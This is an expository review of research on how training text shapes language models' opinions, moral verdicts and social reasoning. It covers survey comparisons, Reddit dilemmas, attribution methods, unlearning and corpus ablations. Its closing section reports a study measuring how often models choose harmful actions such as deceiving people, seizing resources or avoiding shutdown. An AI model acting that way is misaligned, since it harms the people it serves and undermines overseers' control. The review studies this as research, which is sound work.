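Researchers can use opinion surveys to study models whose training text is secret. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares nine models with 60 groups of Americans, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center. For each question, it measures how far the probabilities a model assigns to the answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the shares of the group that chose each answer. A score of 1 is a perfect match. If the four answers run from "a great deal" to "not at all" and everyone in a group chooses the first, a model that always chooses the second scores 0.67, and one that always chooses the last scores 0.

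The base models' opinions were closest to those of people with low incomes and moderate politics, while the opinions of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The differences were small. The base model davinci scored 0.801 for similarity to people with incomes under $30,000 and 0.777 for those with $100,000 or more. The feedback-trained model text-davinci-003 reversed that order, scoring 0.692 and 0.708. Both of its scores were lower partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while people in every group disagree among themselves.

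Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble one another because they imitate similar pools of internet writers. Feedback training may instead explain why the later models lean liberal, since the groups they matched best resemble the workers who rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. However, OpenAI has not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial products.

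*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeats the measurement with GPT-4.1, which scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. These scores cannot separate the influence of the corpus from that of post-training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares them more directly by testing three base models and their post-trained versions. On Pew questions, the base models were better at imitating respondents, while the post-trained versions were generally better at estimating how a group's answers divide.

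A model can estimate a group's opinions accurately without answering as its members would. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated percentages and got the direction of about 80% of 382 differences between groups right. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) instead had six models answer as individual citizens, and each got the direction right in fewer than half of 110 comparisons. Asking a model to estimate opinion therefore tests its knowledge and reveals little about which opinions it would express by default.

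### Verdicts on everyday quarrels

Political surveys miss much of what people write about their own lives. When Ceron and colleagues grouped 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest group was casual conversation, with 4,436. The moral judgments in such writing are more often about friends, partners and relatives than about governments. Researchers often study these judgments using r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and commenters decide who was in the wrong.

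In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected posts from the second half of 2024, after the training cutoff of the GPT models they tested. Because models might still recognise the forum's style, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post and then asked it three times whether the result came from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified as coming from the forum, leaving 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments by commenters.

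They then compared the share of commenters who found the conduct acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that did. The closest of the ten models differed from the commenters by 25 percentage points on average. The gap was small when nearly all commenters agreed, but rose to about 34 points for GPT models when commenters were almost evenly split. In those cases, the GPT models often kept giving the same answer, usually "acceptable". Such splits are common on the forum. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites a dataset of 625,000 judgments on 32,000 dilemmas, many of which had no clear consensus.

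The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for the commenters' top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'. Nine of the ten values were on both lists, but the models mentioned them in very different proportions than the commenters did.

A single comparison with the forum also assumes that the model's verdict is stable. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this assumption with 2,939 posts from early 2025 and four models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5. They changed how each story was told or how the prompt asked for a verdict, and counted how often the model's verdict changed rather than how often it agreed with the forum.

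| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None: same text judged again | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| Trivial edits, such as a detail about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added cues, such as friends' opinions | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view or without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Post given with no instructions | 55% |

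In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but switched to blaming him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Some changes in verdict are reasonable, because added cues can be relevant evidence and a retelling can shift the emphasis. A verdict that changes because the prompt asks for the explanation first is harder to justify. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the prompt's structure changed.

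The most important result for the comparison with Reddit came from giving models the posts without instructions. The models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of these cases, compared with 38.2% under the usual prompt, which supplied the forum's labels. Without instructions, they mostly offered support and practical advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva balanced this sample across types of verdict, so neither figure describes posts in general, and another model inferred the verdicts from the free-form replies. Still, the size of the difference suggests that the usual prompt leads a model to act as a judge on the forum, which it may not do when someone simply asks for help.

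Agreement with r/AmItheAsshole is weak evidence that a model learned its morals there. Most people would condemn a man who reads his sister's diary aloud, and a model could learn that norm from novels, advice columns or the people who rate its answers. Also, 63% of judgments in Russo and colleagues' collection cleared the narrator, so a model that tends to reassure people would often agree with the commenters whatever text it was trained on. Disagreement does not rule out the forum's influence either, because post-training could have changed what the model learned from it. To test for that influence, researchers would need to trace the model's verdicts to particular documents or compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the forum's text.

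## Tracing model behaviour back to training documents

Data attribution methods estimate how much particular training documents contributed to a model's output. Text-matching methods look for training passages that share wording with the output. Gradient methods calculate whether training on a document would have made that output more likely. Both need access to the training corpus, so outsiders cannot apply them to the leading commercial models.

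### Pages that share a model's words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present *OLMoTrace*, a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur there word for word. For speed, it uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text. Doubling the size of the corpus adds only about one step to a search. The tool then ranks the matching documents with BM25, a formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

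Exact matching misses paraphrased text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens but much worse than a competing method on passages of more than 15, because each new name broke the match and longer passages contained more of them. The same problem arises in prose. If a model learned from a thousand forum comments that reading someone's diary aloud is cruel, but its output worded the idea differently, OLMoTrace would probably find none of those comments.

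In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments made by the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The model answered questions from several moral test sets, reasoning step by step before deciding whether an action was permissible. Across 26,382 English answers, about 3.1% of the tokens matched training text. The share was almost identical for right and wrong answers, and only about 1% of the matched tokens were in the decision itself. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalises from its training text and does not simply copy moral verdicts.

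Farid and colleagues' evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the figures. A decision is only a word or a digit, so it contains little text to match. They also capped the density of matches at 0.05, which limited how much copying the search could find.

The pages with the most matches include both casual and edited writing. An online textbook chapter on ethical decision-making in management has the most, with 10,923, followed by a debate about utilitarianism on a public debating site, with 10,278. Three of the top ten addresses belong to one pastor's blog, and another is a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Two of the pastor's addresses have exactly 8,159 matches each, probably because one is a monthly archive that repeats the other's text.

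Vocabulary explains at least part of this ranking. Both the model's answers to questions about formal ethical theories and essays on moral philosophy tend to use terms such as "utilitarianism". These terms were almost absent from the matches for questions about everyday morality. A forum comment that just calls somebody selfish shares few phrases with a step-by-step moral analysis, so it would rank low even if thousands like it had shaped the model's verdict. Farid and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused a judgment.

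They also traced answers in five other languages, and found that most of the matching pages were in the same language as the answer. They argue from this that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different training text. But their evidence that the reasoning is similar comes from another model, Qwen3.5-27B, so the study does not show that different documents led to the same reasoning in any single model.

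### From shared wording to influence

Influence functions do not depend on shared wording. They estimate what would happen if a developer gave one training document slightly more weight and trained the model again. Koh and Liang introduced them to research on neural networks in 2017. For a training document d and a query q, which consists of a question and an answer,

influence(d, q) = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

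Here L is the penalty that training is designed to reduce. Its gradient, ∇L, lists, for each parameter, how fast the penalty would rise if that parameter increased. H, the Hessian, is a table of how these rates change as the parameters change, calculated over the whole training corpus. A positive result means that extra weight on the document would make the answer more probable.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. A model with seven billion parameters therefore has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, far too many to calculate. Researchers approximate it instead, as Grosse and colleagues did for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

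The simplest approximation leaves the Hessian out. One training step on document d changes the parameters by −η∇L(d), where η is a small step size. The penalty on the query then falls by about η∇L(q) · ∇L(d). Dividing the product of the two gradients by their lengths gives their cosine similarity:

cos(d, q) = ∇L(d) · ∇L(q) / (|∇L(d)| |∇L(q)|)

The cosine ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a model had only two parameters and the query's gradient were (2, 1). Suppose also that two documents, which need not share any words with the query, had gradients (1, 2) and (−1, 1). For the first document, the dot product with the query's gradient is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. Both gradients have length √5, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8, and training on the document would make the answer more probable. For the second, the dot product is −1 and the cosine is −1/√10, or about −0.32, so training on it would make the answer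 less probable.

TrackStar, which Matlin and colleagues used in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, is close to this simplified form. It compresses the gradient for each of the model's main components to 256 numbers, partly corrects for the missing Hessian, scales the result to length one and adds up the similarities across components. Each document then takes up about 8 kilobytes. Calculating the gradients still took about 20,000 graphics processor (GPU) hours, half of the project's total.

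### Which documents help with social reasoning

Matlin and colleagues studied the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Using WebOrganizer, they sorted about 1.1 billion web pages and PDFs from its corpus into 576 bins, one for each combination of topic and format, such as forum questions about social life. They took up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.68 million in total, and estimated how much each document raised or lowered the probability of the correct answers in four tests.

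| Test | Subject | Questions | Format with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Everyday social situations | 10,000 | Customer support, +1.07 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Knowledge of social science | 3,077 | Documentation, +2.40 |
| ARC-Challenge | Scientific reasoning | 1,172 | Documentation, +1.97 |
| MMLU STEM | Knowledge of science and mathematics | 3,018 | Documentation, +2.29 |

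Because scores for individual documents are noisy, Matlin and colleagues averaged them within each bin. They then converted each average to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean of all bins for the same test. The scores in the table are averages across topics. A negative z-score means that a bin helped less than average, not necessarily that it did harm.

The document gradients came from the base model, but the query gradients came from its post-trained version, which follows the test format more reliably. Treating gradients from two different models as comparable adds another approximation.

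Across all 576 bins, SocialIQA's scores correlated with those of each other test at 0.22 or less, while the other three tests correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.86. Literature and social life were helpful topics for SocialIQA but scored below average for the other three. Among formats, customer support, frequently asked questions (FAQs) and question-and-answer forums did well for SocialIQA, although documentation also scored +0.44.

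There is some evidence that casual personal writing helps with social reasoning. Of the 20 highest-scoring bins for SocialIQA, four contain mainly personal writing: forum questions about social life, forum questions about fashion, comment sections about art, and individuals' "about" pages on social life. None of the other tests has a bin of these kinds in its top 20. The bin of forum questions about social life, which most resembles r/AmItheAsshole, ranked ninth for SocialIQA. Its pages contain 15.6 words about mental states per 1,000, three times the sample average.

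However, personal writing does not dominate the results. None of SocialIQA's top 20 bins is made up of personal blogs, even though blogs are the largest personal format on the web. Half of the 20 contain documentation, legal notices, tutorials or tables of data, on subjects such as industry and health. Results for edited text were also mixed. Academic writing scored well on the three tests other than SocialIQA, while news articles scored below average on all four.

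### The book-club bin

The highest-scoring bin for SocialIQA was customer support about literature, at +16.0. Matlin and colleagues describe its contents as short, dialogue-rich questions and answers from book clubs. The pages average 245 words and use "you" and related pronouns about three times as often as the rest of the sample. The bin scored +17.6 for questions the model answered correctly and +4.5 for those it got wrong.

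A score this extreme affects the wider averages. The squares of the 576 z-scores add up to 576, and this bin contributes 256, or 44% of the variation between bins. Without it, the average for customer support falls from +1.07 to about +0.42, level with documentation. The bin also adds 0.67 to the average for literature, so much of the apparent benefit of literature may come from one unusual group of pages. The contrast between SocialIQA and the other tests is more robust, since it persisted when Matlin and colleagues repeatedly resampled the bins, which leaves out any given bin about 37% of the time.

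The label may be unreliable. The full bin has only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion documents, so the classifiers could have filled it entirely by mistake if they misplaced just one document in 32,000. The description of its contents also fits a discussion group better than a help desk.

Small bins also make it harder to tell what shaped the model. Book-club questions, for example, may help a great deal per page but contribute little in total. Matlin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents from every bin, so they measured how much a typical document of each kind helps, regardless of how many the corpus contains. When they weighted bins by their number of tokens, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from bigger bins of technical and tutorial pages.

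Creative writing, which includes short stories and chapters of novels, had a near-neutral average effect on SocialIQA. Matlin and colleagues take this as a sign that narrative form alone does not explain the results. But the effect varied by topic, and creative writing about home life and hobbies ranked in the top 20. Experiments that train models on stories can test the value of narrative more directly.

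### Making the model forget

Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to test influence scores, which are predictions about training. Unlearning trains a finished model to become worse at predicting chosen documents while keeping its performance on others. If the chosen documents support an ability, unlearning them should damage that ability.

For each of the 24 topics, they made the base model forget the 200 documents with the most influence on a test and, in a separate run, 200 random documents from the same topic. They did this three times for each topic and test. The table gives the median extra fall in accuracy from forgetting the influential documents rather than the random ones.

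| Test | Accuracy before | Extra damage, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.2 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The SocialIQA result was clear but small. The MMLU STEM result passed one statistical test and failed another, and MMLU Social Sciences showed no reliable effect. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones.

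Even for SocialIQA, this experiment supports only part of the account, because both sets of documents came from the same topic. It shows that TrackStar can pick out useful documents within a topic, but not that literature matters more than, say, transport. Matlin and colleagues came closer to testing that when they made the model forget 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. Forgetting documents about education and jobs, not literature, did the most damage on average across the four tests. For SocialIQA, forgetting random documents from the whole corpus did about as much harm as forgetting documents from many of the individual topics.

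In another experiment, unlearning and attribution gave different results. ToMBench tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Matlin and colleagues made the model forget pages about social life, then tested it on hints, social blunders and stories in which people do not mean what they say. After subtracting the drop in a control run, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points on the main measure and by 24 on another. Forgetting science pages had almost no effect. Yet in the attribution results, social life had only a middling influence score for ToMBench, and across topics the scores did not predict how much accuracy fell after unlearning.

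This is better evidence than the influence scores that writing about friends, families and relationships supports social understanding. But it is not evidence about personal writing specifically, because the topic includes edited articles and official pages as well as forum posts. Unlearning also differs from training a model without the documents, because it changes a finished model and can damage abilities that the documents never supported.

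### From social understanding to moral judgment

SocialIQA measures a model's ability to understand social situations. A question in its style might be how a woman will feel after her brother reads her diary aloud at dinner. A model that answers "humiliated" has understood the situation but may still excuse the brother. That understanding is useful for manipulating people as well as for advising them kindly.

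Matlin and colleagues also ran four sets of moral questions through TrackStar. The last column of the table shows how many bins in each top 20 contain blogs, comment sections, user reviews, question-and-answer forums or individuals' "about" pages.

| Moral test | Questions | Accuracy (chance) | Highest-scoring bin | Personal bins in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU moral and humanities | 1,652 | 53.3% (25%) | Literature, customer support | 0 |
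| ETHICS, without its justice questions | 17,263 | 56.6% (50%) | Industry, documentation | 0 |
| MORABLES | 709 | 26.0% (20%) | Politics, legal notices | 0 |
| MoralExceptQA | 148 | 63.5% (50%) | Social life, documentation | 6 |

These results give little support to the idea that moral judgment comes mainly from casual writing. For three of the four tests, most of the top bins contain documentation, legal notices, academic writing or tables. Several of these bins also scored highly on the science tests, so they may help with multiple-choice questions in general. The exception is MoralExceptQA, where personal writing is prominent among the top bins, but that test has only 148 questions and its highest-scoring bin contains only 436 documents.

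Matlin and colleagues include only the MMLU questions in their main evidence, because the model did not do well enough on the other tests or those tests were too small. It scored below chance on the justice questions from ETHICS, which they excluded. They did not use unlearning to check any of the moral results.

The moral tests also have answer keys, and TrackStar estimated each document's effect on the probability of the listed answer. Researchers can learn little from this about cases in which people disagree, where a model's values would show most clearly. To trace values, they could instead use two defensible answers to the same quarrel, such as "he owes her an apology" and "she is overreacting". For each document, they would subtract its influence on the second answer from its influence on the first. A positive difference would mean that the document shifted the model towards the first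 answer. They could then compare these differences between forum posts and newspaper columns about the same kind of quarrel.

Even that experiment would compare kinds of document rather than groups of people. The same engineer may write a software manual and a furious post about a neighbour, and WebOrganizer would put them in different categories. The categories also don't show whether anyone gave permission for training.

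### Work on values, style and credit

*Assert, don't describe* (2026) deals with values more directly, reporting experiments on reasoning about animal welfare. Training on text that passed moral judgment on a scene shifted a model more than training on concrete descriptions of the same scene. If this extends to human quarrels, commenters who call someone cruel may have more effect per word than a novelist who describes the cruelty without judging it.

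The same paper cites a 2026 study which found that Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates changed models' predictions. In that study, concrete language about companies' commitments had more total influence than evaluative scorecards. The two findings need not conflict, because changing what a model predicts about companies is different from changing how it reasons about animals. The Wikipedia study also shows that a small group of motivated writers can affect a model's output through public text.

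Other methods could help researchers study persona and style. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) introduces a method that trains one copy of a model towards an output and another away from it, then identifies the training documents on which the two copies' penalties differ most. The method works for stylistic as well as factual outputs, and its estimates agreed closely with results from retraining models from scratch. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines attribution with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

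*Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a document may receive a high influence score because it shares some incidental feature with the query. A forum post about a stolen diary might influence a moral verdict through its opinion of the thief, or merely because the post and the query are both first-person stories. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the documents.

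Retraining is a more direct check, but it takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for retraining. Few researchers would have the computing power to repeat that for every opinion a model expresses.

These uncertainties matter to writers because attribution could help decide who receives credit or payment for training text. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A developer who wanted to pay a blogger less could pick a method that gave the blogger's posts a low score, and the blogger could pick one that scored them highly.

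## Training models from scratch on one kind of text

Attribution methods estimate how a document affected a model. Researchers can test the effect of text directly with a corpus ablation, in which they train otherwise identical models with and without part of the corpus and compare them. Soldaini and colleagues used ablations to build the Dolma corpus, changing one decision about the data at a time while keeping the model's design and training procedure fixed.

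Training models from scratch on one kind of text is the strongest way to study how text affects a model. If two models differ only in their training text, any difference in their behaviour must come from the text or from chance. A model sharing a corpus's leanings is weaker evidence that the corpus caused them, because post-training or a different corpus could be responsible.

### Choices in designing an ablation

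The measured effect of one kind of text depends on what, if anything, replaces it in the comparison model's training data. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens includes 10 billion from forums. Researchers could train one model on the full corpus and another on the 90 billion tokens from other sources, but the second model would see less text overall. If they made up the difference with more news, books and code, any difference between the models might come from the added text instead of the missing forum posts.

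Training a model only on forum comments can also show whether they are enough to teach a norm, which removing them from the training data cannot. For example, forum comments and advice columns may each be enough to teach a model that reading a sister's diary aloud is cruel. An ablation that removed the forum comments would then show no effect, because the model would still learn the norm from the advice columns.

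Chance also affects a model's scores, because training starts from random numbers and takes documents in random order. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, repeating the training three times for the largest models, which had about one billion parameters. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs reached two percentage points on most tasks. If scores on nine tasks each varied this much, independently of one another, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the difference between two such averages would have one of about 0.9. These figures are close to a worst case, but they help in judging studies that trained each model only once.

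### One register per model

Myntti and colleagues trained 19 models with the same architecture and 1.71 billion parameters each, on up to 100 billion tokens. Twelve each learned from one type of web page, selected by its register label, and five learned from combinations of types. The other two learned from unsorted web text, one from a random sample of HPLT v2, which also supplied the labelled pages, and the other from FineWeb, a more carefully filtered corpus. Each run took 10,752 GPU-hours.

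The models then answered nine sets of multiple-choice questions on school science, general knowledge, physical and social common sense, and similar subjects. Myntti and colleagues weight the nine sets equally. The last column of the table instead uses the testing software's average, which mostly reflects one set, MMLU, because it counts each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate test.

| Training text | Nine tests weighted equally | MMLU subjects counted separately |
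|---|---|---|
| Pages labelled both how-to and informational | 46.5% | 31.5% |
| Unsorted HPLT v2 | 45.7% | 32.8% |
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2% | 33.0% |
| Opinion | 44.7% | 31.8% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% | 29.4% |
| Narrative | 44.1% | 29.7% |
| Informational description | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% | 29.8% |
| Speech | 42.2% | 30.4% |
| News | 41.8% | 30.5% |
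| Advertising and commercial sites | 39.3% | 27.7% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% | 28.1% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% | 27.1% |

With equal weights, the unsorted mix beat every one of the twelve registers except the hybrid of how-to and informational pages. Myntti and colleagues rank opinion fourth, although its final score is practically the same as how-to instructions'. They had not expected opinion to do so well. Discussion forums scored 1.6 points lower than opinion, speech 2.4 points lower and news 2.9 points lower.

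The ranking depends partly on how the benchmarks are weighted. When MMLU gets most of the weight, informational description rises from seventh place to first and beats the mix, while how-to instructions fall well behind. Opinion still beats discussion, and descriptive text still beats news.

Scores on individual tests varied even more. The how-to model did better than almost all the others on physical common sense but was among the worst on MMLU. The narrative and opinion models were among the best on SocialIQA, the test of everyday social situations, but the narrative model barely beat random guessing on the harder science questions.

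The social gains were small, however. Accuracy on SocialIQA rose by about three percentage points for the narrative and hybrid models between the first checkpoint, at two billion tokens, and the last. These were the largest increases among the models. Magnusson and colleagues also found that small experiments poorly predicted which corpus would produce the best results on SocialIQA. A three-point gain in a single run is therefore only modest evidence that training on stories improves social understanding.

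If stories did help, it is also unclear which ones. News makes up about three-quarters of the narrative register's tokens, but the news model did worse on SocialIQA than the narrative model. The benefit may have come from the remaining quarter, which includes blogs, or from the greater variety of the whole register. Myntti and colleagues did not train a model on blogs alone.

### Combining registers

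Myntti and colleagues built their combinations by starting with equal parts of three strong registers (types of text) and adding one register at a time. Each model was still trained on 100 billion tokens, so every addition reduced the share of the other registers.

| Training text | Nine tests weighted equally | MMLU subjects counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, how-to and descriptions | 46.6% | 32.1% |
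| The same, plus opinion | 47.5% | 33.2% |
| The same, plus narrative | 47.2% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus discussion | 46.4% | 32.5% |
| The same, plus speech | 46.5% | 32.5% |
| Unsorted HPLT v2 | 45.7% | 32.8% |
| FineWeb | 46.6% | 33.1% |

All five combinations beat the unsorted mix when the tests were weighted equally, and the two best also beat FineWeb. Adding opinion raised both averages by about one point, which is some evidence that opinion contributes something the instructions and descriptions lack.

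The evidence against forum text is weaker. Adding discussion lowered the equally weighted average by 0.9 points, about as much as chance might produce, but raised the other average by 0.5. Myntti and colleagues suggest that discussion and speech either harm these abilities or help less than the text they displace. In the final scores, however, the model with speech did slightly better than the one before it.

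### Removing one source at a time

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. In one group of experiments, they divided the Pile into nine parts and, for each part, trained a model on the other eight. They then trained all the models on one set of questions and answers and tested them on 27 sets. According to the paper's listed settings, every model was pretrained on about 185 billion tokens, so those with smaller corpora were trained twice on more of their text.

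The table shows the percentage change relative to a model trained on the whole Pile. The common-sense column covers three of the question sets, including SocialIQA. The last column combines measures of how often a model continued a prompt with text that a classifier rated toxic.

| Part removed | Corpus left | All questions | Common sense | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 73% | −4.9 | −8.0 | −2.1 |
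| Books | 93% | −2.8 | −6.5 | −6.2 |
| Web pages that Reddit users linked to | 93% | −1.4 | −5.8 | −5.2 |
| Biomedical papers | 85% | −1.4 | −5.9 | −0.2 |
| Legal text | 91% | −0.7 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| Wikipedia | 98% | −0.4 | −4.4 | +4.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 81% | −0.2 | −5.8 | +0.6 |
| Other academic text | 87% | +0.2 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| "Social" text | 99% | +0.3 | −3.5 | +0.4 |

Removing books did far more damage than their share of the corpus would suggest. Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should collect more varied web pages and books, and should avoid leaving out any source if they want a generally capable model.

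Removing the "social" part of the corpus is this study's closest test of removing private and casual writing. That part contains the Enron emails, chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system and text from the technology forum Hacker News. Removing it barely changed the main results, but this is weak evidence about emails or forums in general, because the part makes up only about 1% of the corpus and also includes film subtitles and proceedings of the European Parliament.

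The common-sense results also call for caution, because removing biomedical papers appears to have hurt common-sense performance almost as much as removing books, which is hard to explain by the content of the papers. Every row is compared with the same model, so if that model happened to do unusually well on common sense, every removal would look harmful. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to repeat their experiments.

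### Why "casual" and "edited" are too coarse

Opinion pages and forum threads both contain much unedited writing by individuals, but they had different effects on models' ability. News and reference text also differed in their effects, although both are usually edited. In Myntti and colleagues' equally weighted average, models trained on descriptions of things and people scored 3.4 points higher than those trained on news. Models trained on opinion, much of it casual, also outscored the news models.

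Edited sources can also affect toxic output in opposite directions. Removing books from the Pile reduced toxic output, while removing Wikipedia increased it. Longpre and colleagues found that the books scored 3.5 times the Pile's average for toxicity and 4.3 times for profanity, compared with 1.6 and 1.7 times for the "social" text. Carefully edited fiction may still contain threats made by its characters. The changes in toxic output were small, though, and the Pile's books include some that no publisher had accepted.

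A register can mix casual and edited text, so a finding about one register does not show whether editing caused the result. Researchers could test this by training one model on bloggers' drafts and another on professionally edited versions of the same posts.

The poor result for news is also weak evidence about what happens when news publishers withdraw their articles from a broad corpus, because the news model was trained only on news.

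### Filtering toxic text

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on filtered versions of C4, a corpus of web pages. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier that scores text for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identities. They measured quality with a classifier that gives higher scores to pages resembling Wikipedia and books. They also reversed each filter, removing the least toxic or the highest-quality pages. The table again shows percentage changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered text.

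| Pages removed from C4 | Corpus left | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic, light filter | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Most toxic, strong filter | 76% | −2.1 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Most toxic, strongest filter | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.6 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Lowest quality, light filter | 91% | +2.7 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
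| Lowest quality, strong filter | 46% | +0.9 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.3 | −0.9 | +9.7 |

The strongest toxicity filter halved the model's toxic output, but it also made the model worse at answering questions and at recognising toxic text, an ability that content moderators need. Longpre and colleagues note that some of the decline in question answering may have come from training on less text. That cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of pages improved question answering.

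Filtering out low-quality pages improved question answering but increased toxic output. Filtering out the highest-quality pages increased toxic output by a similar amount, so the result does not simply mean that better writing is more toxic. Longpre and colleagues did not expect both filters to have this effect and did not establish why they did.

They recommended that developers use pretraining to teach a model to recognise toxic text and rely on later methods to stop it from producing any. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, up to 25% of the corpus. They trained each version twice.

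Before any correction, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained on none, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. Preference training reversed the order, lowering the 4chan model's score to 27.5 and the clean model's to 38.9. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers made much less difference, with scores of 37.6 and 39.3.

Li and colleagues also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. Even weak steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity score to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the clean model. The benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and it shrank at higher proportions. Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity further, but the model then predicted ordinary text worse than the clean model did under equally strong steering.

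Their explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for, so some concepts overlap. They measure a concept's overlap as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity behaves the same way, suppressing it would do less damage to unrelated abilities in a model trained on more toxic text. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly better inside the model trained with 4chan posts.

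This experiment is among the few to vary the amount of casual personal writing, but it cannot separate the effects of toxicity from those of 4chan's other features. Li and colleagues did not add an equal amount of text from a polite forum, so the effects could partly come from short posts, slang or more variety. The models were also small and were trained on far less text than a commercial model would be.

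### Ablations of voice and values

None of these experiments measured moral judgments or political opinions. The experiments by Myntti and colleagues and by Magnusson and colleagues measured only ability. Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues also measured toxic output, but this is a poor guide to values because a model can swear while defending someone.

Roland and So (2026) offer some evidence on persona in *Generative AI & Fictionality*. They trained two versions of BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words, on two billion words each. The first was trained only on Wikipedia, and the second on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. On unseen novels, the second model predicted 66% of hidden words correctly, compared with 54% for the first. Even on Wikipedia, where the second model did slightly worse overall, it was better at predicting words such as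 "you", "she", "know" and "could".

The models also wrote in different voices. The Wikipedia model produced statements about elections, birds' nests and chart positions. In a sample of 50 sentences from the model whose training data included novels, about half contained dialogue and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. Fiction widened the range of speakers the model could imitate. Roland and So did not test which of these speakers it would favour when giving advice. The novels came from Smashwords, a self-publishing site, so they do not represent professionally edited fiction.

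The ablation closest to a test of values varied the topic of the training text. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They gave each model the role of an AI assistant in thousands of invented situations and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving people, seizing resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before post-training. The second set of questions covered situations for which the researchers had written no training documents.

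| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

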